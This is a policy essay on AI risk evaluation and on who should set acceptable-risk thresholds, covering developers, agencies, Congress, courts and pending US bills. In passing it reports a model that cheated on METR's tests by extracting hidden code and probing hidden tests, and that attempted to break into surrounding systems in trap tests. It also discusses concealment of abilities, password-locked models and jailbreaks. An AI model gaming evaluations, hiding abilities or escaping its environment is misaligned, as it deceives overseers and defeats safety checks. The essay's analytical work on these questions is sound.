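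Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that such judgements also come up long before the final conclusion. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers in 1978, and others re-examined them in 1980 and 1990. The three groups reported different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and counting them as tumours tends to overstate the danger, while leaving them out tends to understate it.

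AI evaluators face many borderline cases. If an answer about a pathogen is mostly right but leaves out a difficult step, a grader has to decide how to mark it. A red team has to decide when it has tried hard enough. Each choice makes evaluators less likely to underestimate a model's danger but more likely to overestimate it, or the reverse.

Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence to demand and using them in place of evidence. An evaluator may run more tests because missing a bioweapons risk would be terrible, but it may not lower a score because the developer is important to the economy. A technical body can't avoid using values to decide how much evidence is enough, but it can forbid evaluators from substituting them for evidence.

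### A result that depended on the rules

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

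METR (2026) detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the result under three rules.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
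|---|---|---|
| **As failure, its standard rule** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out of the data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Under the standard scoring rule, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Its estimated time horizon is more than 20 times longer if cheating counts as success. A law that required extra safeguards above a 40-hour horizon would have covered the model under only two of the three scoring rules.

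Each rule can be defended. An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries that the model could break out of a test environment might count it as success, because breaking out would take the same skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Leaving the attempts out is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

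METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well have been right, but it shows how much an evaluator may have to rely on evidence from outside its own test.

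The cheating was also open to interpretation. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught bad behaviour and that the company had reported it. But METR said it might worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A standard reporting form can record the number of incidents, but it can't show whether a drop means that a model is misbehaving less or hiding it better.

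OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before it came out. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A public standard for reporting could at least remove the developer's right to approve the text.

The test set-up can matter as much as the scoring rule. Evaluators connect a model to a test through software called a harness, and a good harness can bring out more of the model's ability than a basic one. As a hypothetical example, a model might solve 60% of a set of tasks with a standard harness and 95% with one its developer designed to help it manage information as it works.

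The 60% is the better figure for comparing models if every model gets the same harness, but the 95% better shows what this model can do with good software. In a safety test, choosing between the two would also mean judging which mistake is worse. A standard harness would make results comparable, but it might miss abilities that an attacker could bring out with better software.

### Who writes the benchmark?

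Evaluators make an even more basic choice when they decide what to test for, as the White House did when it based its June 2026 order on cyber capabilities alone.

Khan makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which OpenAI wants CAISI to learn to measure. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," she writes. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would officially write the methods, but it would develop them with the AI companies and rely on measurements those companies supplied. Even if the law itself were neutral, the companies it covered could shape the tests used to apply it.

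She accepts that CAISI needs the developers' knowledge, because so much of the expertise is inside those companies. She proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. If a method became part of a binding rule, American law would also normally require the agency to invite comments and explain any changes. NIST already follows part of this procedure when it publishes drafts. But companies have more staff to send comments than most critics do, so an open process can still favour them.

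### Can better reporting solve the problem?

One reply to the objection is to publish the results under several scoring rules, as METR did. This works well when there are only a few choices. But three ways to treat cheating, two harnesses, three levels of effort to draw out the model's abilities and two statistical methods would produce 36 results. The developer would quote the lowest and its critics the highest, and somebody would still have to choose which figure triggers a legal duty.

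A second reply is that evaluators should report probabilities and leave conclusions to others. Richard Jeffrey made this case against Rudner in 1956, arguing that a scientist does not have to accept or reject a hypothesis. If the evaluator reports a 10% chance of danger, the deciding body can apply its own cut-off, whether that is 1% or 50%. That would solve the problem in the earlier calculation.

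Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that an evaluator who states that the probability is 10% must first decide that the evidence is good enough to support that number. METR's figures illustrate the difficulty. Its standard estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which does not include the estimates under either of the other rules for scoring cheating. The interval covers the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen a rule, but not the uncertainty about which rule to choose. The statistical methods NIST recommends would make each interval more accurate, but an official would still have to decide which row of the table to use.

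A third reply is that the deciding body can make the value judgement, by stating beforehand which errors it will tolerate, and leave the technical body to work out how much testing that requires. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, and the deciding body wants no more than a 5% chance that the evaluator will miss this completely. The evaluator then needs 299 independent attempts, or 459 if the deciding body will accept only a 1% chance of a miss.

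The calculation assumes that the testers try the right things. If they don't know the trick that unlocks an ability, 459 attempts may be no better than 299. Researchers can partly check for this with "password-locked" models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Testers who don't know the password try to find the ability, and how often they fail gives an error rate. A model that learned to conceal something on its own might be harder to catch, so the real error rate could be higher.

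### How much separation survives

A technical body can do much of the routine work while making few judgements about how much harm is tolerable. This work includes recording the exact version of a model, repeating tests, keeping logs, calculating uncertainty intervals and checking evaluators' skills. Official guidance is also furthest along in this area.

The technical body should explain what each scoring rule would mean, and the deciding body should then choose one for each legal threshold. It should choose before anyone tests the model, because once the results are in, everyone knows which rule helps which company. The evaluator should still publish the results under the other rules when they differ a lot, as METR's did, so that people can see how much depends on the choice. If a new kind of behaviour makes the chosen rule unsuitable, the evaluator should be able to ask the deciding body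 for a ruling and publish the answer.

The deciding body should also name the harms that evaluators must test for, since that choice reflects what the public wants protection from. The technical body needs to be free to report dangers that are not on the list, because officials could otherwise avoid an awkward finding by leaving a danger off it.

This evidence doesn't prove that testing and deciding how much risk is acceptable belong in different organisations. The American committee found no clear advantage in separating them, and the European example shows that separation can work, although decisions may still be slow. For AI, the case for a separate evaluator is stronger where politicians might otherwise suppress results, provided that the law protects the evaluator's funding and right to publish. The evaluator would need permanent contact with the deciding body and firm deadlines, because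 a 30-day test window leaves no time for two agencies to exchange letters about what a result means. The deciding body would also need its own specialists to interpret the results, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the evaluators.

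## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Developers, standards committees, agencies, legislatures, presidents and courts have all decided how much risk other people should bear. They differ in what they know about the danger and in who can remove them if they choose badly.

### Developers

A developer sees its test results before anyone else and can act on them overnight. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The next day it announced this and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

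OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, where the top level is Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at this level. In a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In another test, it took over a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

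OpenAI still decided to release Astra because it believed its new safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested both models with traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards off. Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions at first, and more defenders would get them later.

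This restraint delayed parts of Astra's development, and OpenAI defended the slower pace in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. In its announcement, it didn't state how much risk remained or what refusal rate would have kept Astra off the market. There is no agreed figure for judging whether 91.5% is too low.

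Competition can also weaken a developer's limits. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's older scaling policy, which set out the protections needed at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",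 according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could make two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when commercial pressure is strongest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

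Anthropic's chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi examines how far Anthropic broke its earlier promises. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 defends the company, recalling that one aim was to make companies hurry with their safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing. That aim did not require unbreakable commitments. But a company that can rewrite a standard before it falls short avoids much of the embarrassment.

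Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its pause would not slow anyone else. But every other developer can make the same argument, and then none of them pauses, even if all would have preferred to pause together. Anthropic's own policy says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

### Standards bodies

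A standards committee can bind a whole industry to the same limit, so that no company gains an advantage by being careless. Its members are specialists from many companies, universities and agencies, and they can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has set safety standards for steam boilers since 1915, and most states have written its code into law. The code fixes how much stronger a vessel must be than its working pressure requires. In 1999 the society lowered that margin from 4 to 3.5 for a common class of vessels, because steel and design methods had improved. This technical adjustment was also a decision about how much risk people near those vessels should bear.

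The society's history also shows the danger of conflicts of interest. In the 1970s an officer of one of its committees worked for a company that made boiler safety devices. He helped obtain a letter from the society suggesting that a competitor's device broke the code, and his company's salespeople used the letter to discourage the competitor's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law in 1982. A committee on frontier AI could easily face the same conflict, because it would have to draw many of its experts from about five rival developers. It would also have no long record of failures to guide its choice of margin.

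### A specialist agency

An agency can apply one limit to every developer, use secret intelligence and give written reasons that others can challenge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a specialist body, chose the numbers in its 1986 safety goals. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, goes further for AI, arguing in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that no frontier model should reach the public until CAISI or a licensed private verifier has judged it safe.

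Sexton accepts that agencies can be slow. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026, years after Europeans and Asians began using it. Officials have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices when they delay a useful one.

He also worries that an agency inside the executive branch would give the White House a way to interfere. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president may dismiss the sole director of a powerful executive agency at will. An agency with one director could therefore publish its own risk limit and still follow the president's wishes when deciding on a particular model. Sexton would give CAISI at least $100m a year, but a larger budget would not prevent that interference.

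### The legislature

Most people exposed to the risk of an AI-assisted attack have not agreed to it, and many will gain little from the model that creates it. Setting a limit on that risk is therefore a political choice, and supporters of a legislative limit argue that people whom voters can remove from office should make it.

Congress decided how much cancer risk was acceptable in food additives in 1958, when it banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused tumours in rats. Many consumers objected, and within the year Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Later research suggested that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

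Congress had set an absolute limit, then could not accept the result once voters noticed what they would lose. It corrected itself quickly, but the label stayed for more than two decades. An AI statute with a fixed number could go out of date much sooner. Lawmakers may avoid that by using vague wording, as California did in SB 53, which specifies a number of deaths but no probability. Whoever applies the law then decides how much risk is acceptable.

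### The president and cabinet

A president can draw on the intelligence services, weigh a model's dangers against foreign policy and act within hours. The Trump administration acted that quickly twice in June 2026, first against Anthropic and then with OpenAI.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to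 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

The directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Officials had learned of a jailbreak said to unlock Mythos-level abilities in Fable. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the report. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The company added that the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

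It is only partly clear who made the decision. The Commerce Department issued it, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Wiles and Bessent later pressed his department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

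CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome. Because nobody published the results, outsiders can't tell whether they supported the shutdown, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

The administration relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for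 and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Sexton points out that the administration never explained what had changed to make the model safe.

The White House's cyber and science offices requested, rather than ordered, a delay to the full launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026). The offices feared that people could use such models to find software flaws and automate attacks. OpenAI said its own tests had put GPT-5.6 below its highest cyber threshold, but on 26 June it limited the release to a small group of partners, reportedly about 20 business customers.

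OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that he publicly called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked the government choosing the customers. The company called the arrangement a short-term step towards a repeatable process for later releases. Transformer reports that CAISI again had only a marginal role, both when the administration delayed the model and when it approved it.

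Officials did not publish the level of risk they considered too high in either case. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly every new frontier release would have to stop. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but officials offered no other standard that would have ruled out Fable but not its competitors. Sexton asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable, would have led to the same order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Even if officials acted purely on security grounds, they left no public record that could prove it.

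Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### Courts and liability

Courts can decide what level of care was reasonable after someone has suffered harm, when the facts are known, without a numerical risk limit set in advance. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

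Suppose a safeguard costs $20m and removes a 1% chance of $10bn in damage. It prevents $100m in damage on average, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. But a developer with only $1bn can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $10m. It would save money by skipping the safeguard and risking bankruptcy. Liability therefore gives the weakest protection against the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance.

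Judges can refuse to let an industry set its own standard. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that defended weak safeguards by pointing to its competitors could lose for the same reason.

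Courts have said little about how careful an AI developer must be. In one prominent American case, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had considered what the company should have done. Even a clear verdict would come after the harm, too late for the victims of a mass-casualty attack.

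### What campaigners, experts and the public want

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations mainly asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also called for independent audits. The signatories argued that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed alongside Public Citizen and Common Cause, so the demand has support beyond the left. The signatories did not propose an acceptable level of risk or say which part of government should set it. They wanted states to be able to add stricter rules.

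The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 also rejected leaving the choice to companies. They rated five possible answers on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **AI companies alone** | −1.43 |
| **AI companies for now, governments eventually** | −1.03 |
| **Governments alone** | −0.42 |
| **Governments and AI companies together** | −0.03 |
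| **Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people** | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts gave the lowest rating to letting AI companies alone decide how much risk is acceptable. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They wanted academics (1.43) and civil society (1.28) to contribute. They were less keen on input from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knew enough about the technology.

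In the survey, panels received more support than anyone with the power to enforce a limit. A panel can't bind a developer unless a statute says so or an official adopts its recommendation. The questions also treated "governments" as one body, so the answers don't show whether the experts would have preferred an agency, a legislature or a president. The experts answered almost two years before the Fable directive, which might have changed some of their views.

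Public polls rarely ask how much risk people would accept. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This shows strong support for caution, but legislators could not derive an acceptable probability of harm from it. An OECD consultation that ran alongside the expert survey was open to anyone, but only 45 people took part.

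Researchers have also tried to infer the public's tolerance for risk from its behaviour. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of common activities with their benefits. He estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as with skiing, than when the risks are imposed on them. On that reasoning, a limit for frontier AI should be strict, because most potential victims of an attack never chose to use the model.

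But behaviour may be a poor guide to what people find acceptable. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked a small group in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the group thought most were too risky at their current levels of risk. People may put up with a danger because they can't avoid it. The experts in the 2024 survey were neutral (−0.02) about basing AI limits on the risks people accept in everyday life.

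### How much of the choice can Congress hand over?

Congress may let an agency set the risk limit, but the Constitution requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the choice. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently, and has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", without specifying a number. The court added that Congress must give more guidance when the agency's power is broader. An AI law would probably meet the test if it named the harms to prevent and the factors to weigh, but it would be easier to challenge if it only told an agency to make AI safe.

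A vague statute can survive in court and still cause trouble for the agency. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the regulator had not first shown that the existing level posed a "significant" risk. Congress had not set a numerical threshold. In the leading opinion, judges wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing certain petrol fumes might well be. The regulator has since used one in a thousand as a guide.

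Courts now have more say over what unclear statutes mean. For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. If Congress let an agency block models that pose a "catastrophic risk" without defining the phrase, a court could reject the agency's definition.

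Congress can avoid much of this by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term or set the threshold. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would then check that the agency had stayed within that authority and explained its reasoning. Judges also remain fairly deferential on technical findings, so the agency would mostly decide whether, for example, a model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen. The court would decide whether that counts as a catastrophic risk, unless Congress had clearly assigned that question to someone else.

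The statute also needs to state plainly that the agency can keep a model off the market. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. An agency could hardly rely on a general law about technical standards to block a model worth billions.

Export controls get less scrutiny. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual duty to consult the public and from ordinary court review. A developer can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but will find it harder to challenge a decision merely for being badly reasoned. If the Fable directive rested on that Act, the administration used one of its least reviewable powers.

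Congress faces stricter limits when it gives power to private bodies than when it gives power to government agencies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Congress can give private experts an important role, but a public official has to keep control. The federal horse racing authority, for example, is a private body that writes safety rules for the sport. In 2022 an appeals court found its powers unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than check that the authority's rules were consistent with the statute. Congress then let the commission change the rules, and other appeals courts accepted the new arrangement, though the litigation continued.

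The FRONTIER Act's use of licensed verifiers would probably survive a legal challenge, because the verifiers would report their findings to officials and could not issue binding orders. A law would be more vulnerable if it prohibited release without a private verifier's approval and allowed no appeal to an official, or if it automatically made a standards committee's future limits binding.

### Mixed designs

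Congress could set the principle and leave the number to an agency, as it did for air quality. That keeps the broad choice with elected politicians and lets specialists revise the number as the evidence improves. But the agency might never set a number. Nuclear regulators worked under the standard of "adequate protection" for 32 years before they adopted a number. A new president could also appoint people who read the same principle much more loosely.

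Congress could instead set a risk threshold in law and let the agency decide what to do when a risk reaches it. Under a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider further limits on an industry if its emissions still give the most exposed person at least a one in a million lifetime risk of cancer. However, the agency generally treats a risk of up to about 100 in a million as acceptable. Under an AI law, officials could likewise accept risks well above the threshold that Congress set for review.

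Alternatively, government could set an outer limit on risk, and each developer could set a stricter one of its own. Developers could still act on their own evidence, as OpenAI did in August, but competition could not push them past the outer limit. The experts were neutral about this kind of design. If the outer limit is loose, developers still in effect decide how much risk is acceptable, much as they do under the EU's Code of Practice.

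When several bodies share the work, they can all avoid deciding whether a model should be blocked. Sexton makes this criticism of the FRONTIER Act, which gives tasks to developers, auditors, verifiers and the Commerce Department but requires none of them to make that decision before the model reaches the public.

The panels that the experts preferred could follow a procedure that Congress created in 1990 for closing military bases. Members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but they fought to keep the ones in their own states and districts. So an independent commission drew up a list, which the president had to accept or reject as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the entire list. Congress used the procedure four times and never blocked a list.

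An AI commission could propose limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as a single package, so that no company could lobby away only the limit that affected it. Elected politicians would still be responsible for the result. They would first have to agree on who appoints the commission and whether people from the developers may sit on it. A military base stays where it is while a commission deliberates, but AI limits would need frequent revision, and each revision would give the president and Congress another chance to reject the whole package.

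## Who may stop a release, and what if the government runs late?

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a model exceeds a risk limit. American proposals range from publishing the bad result to keeping the model off the market until the government approves it.

### From publication to veto

| Consequence | What officials can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Tell the public what they found | Release the model and say nothing |
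| **Advice that needs an answer** | Recommend changes and require a reply | Release the model unchanged after explaining why |
| **Corrective order** | Require a repair, with penalties for refusing | Release the model once it has made the repair |
| **Court order** | Ask a judge to stop the model | Carry on until the judge rules |
| **Agency veto** | Stop the model themselves | Ask a judge to reverse the decision |

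A court order and an agency veto can both stop a release, but the government must sue to get a court order, whereas the developer must sue to overturn a veto. Delay can hurt whichever side has to sue. Frontier models age quickly, so a developer that overturns a veto after six months may be left with an outdated model. If the government takes six months to win a court order, it may be trying to recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

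In an emergency, an American federal court can act faster by issuing a temporary restraining order within a day or so. If the judge has not heard the other side, the order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended for the same length of time. Officials would need convincing evidence almost immediately, and some of it might be classified.

American merger law already combines a waiting period with a court order. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but they need a court order to stop the merger.

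### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reproduces with her comments, would make evaluation compulsory but leave the release decision to the developer. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI would examine their abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, then recommend changes. Its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and say how it had responded.

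This advice requires an answer, and it could still influence a developer because a company that ignored a published warning would have to explain itself to customers and insurers. An injured person could also use the warning in court as evidence of carelessness.

Khan thinks disclosure and later liability would work for most of the framework. She thinks they are weakest for catastrophic risks, because a developer could read CAISI's warning, disagree and release the model anyway.

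### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that governments should be able to block or reverse unsafe releases, as they can with cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The framework Anthropic published with his essay offers lawmakers options for doing this.

Under the main option, an agency would look for any of four violations: the developer failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation; its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

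The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could also seek restrictions on a model already on the market. Under the framework, lawmakers could either give the agency a veto by letting it impose these measures itself or require it to seek court orders.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is narrower and more specific, and would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department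 would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal body or official could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

Anthropic's draft takes its figures from California's law, which uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for. The draft instead uses them as a condition for stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident had caused damage or deaths on that scale. Officials would only have to show a risk of such harm, but they would have no past case to point to.

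Showing that the risk is imminent could be even harder. A terrorist group might need a year of laboratory work after getting a model's help, so a judge could find the danger real but not imminent. In a 1996 case about toxic waste, the Supreme Court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it exists now, even if people feel its effects later. Congress could avoid years of argument by putting that definition in an AI law.

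The draft's reported conditions for blocking a release also leave out the procedural violations in the June framework. If a developer gave its evaluator two days and no access to the version without safeguards, an agency could try to stop further releases on that ground alone under the framework. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would apparently still need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which the evaluator could not have collected.

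Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department but could certify their own qualifications, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but that change alone would not make a model easier to block.

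Amodei published a broader outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposed independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before developing their models further.

### Other proposals in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules and the National Security Agency (NSA) would review each covered model before release. Developers would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

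Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, so in practice the recommendations would be corrective orders. They would amount to a veto if the agency could recommend against any release or ask for a safeguard that nobody knew how to build. Gottheimer complained in June that the White House's voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). He also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

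*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on a draft bill that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would let the government block certain unsafe models, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

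Two proposals use the name SAFE AI Act. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy announced an outline of one on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Its place on the scale will depend on the legal text still to come, particularly whether officials can stop a release or only recommend against it. The other, from Senator Mark Warner, would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That process would not stop a release unless the law attached a consequence to failure.

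The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, deals with emergencies after a model is running. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model, for example after a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2m a day for failing to meet the kill-switch requirement and up to $20m a day for defying an order.

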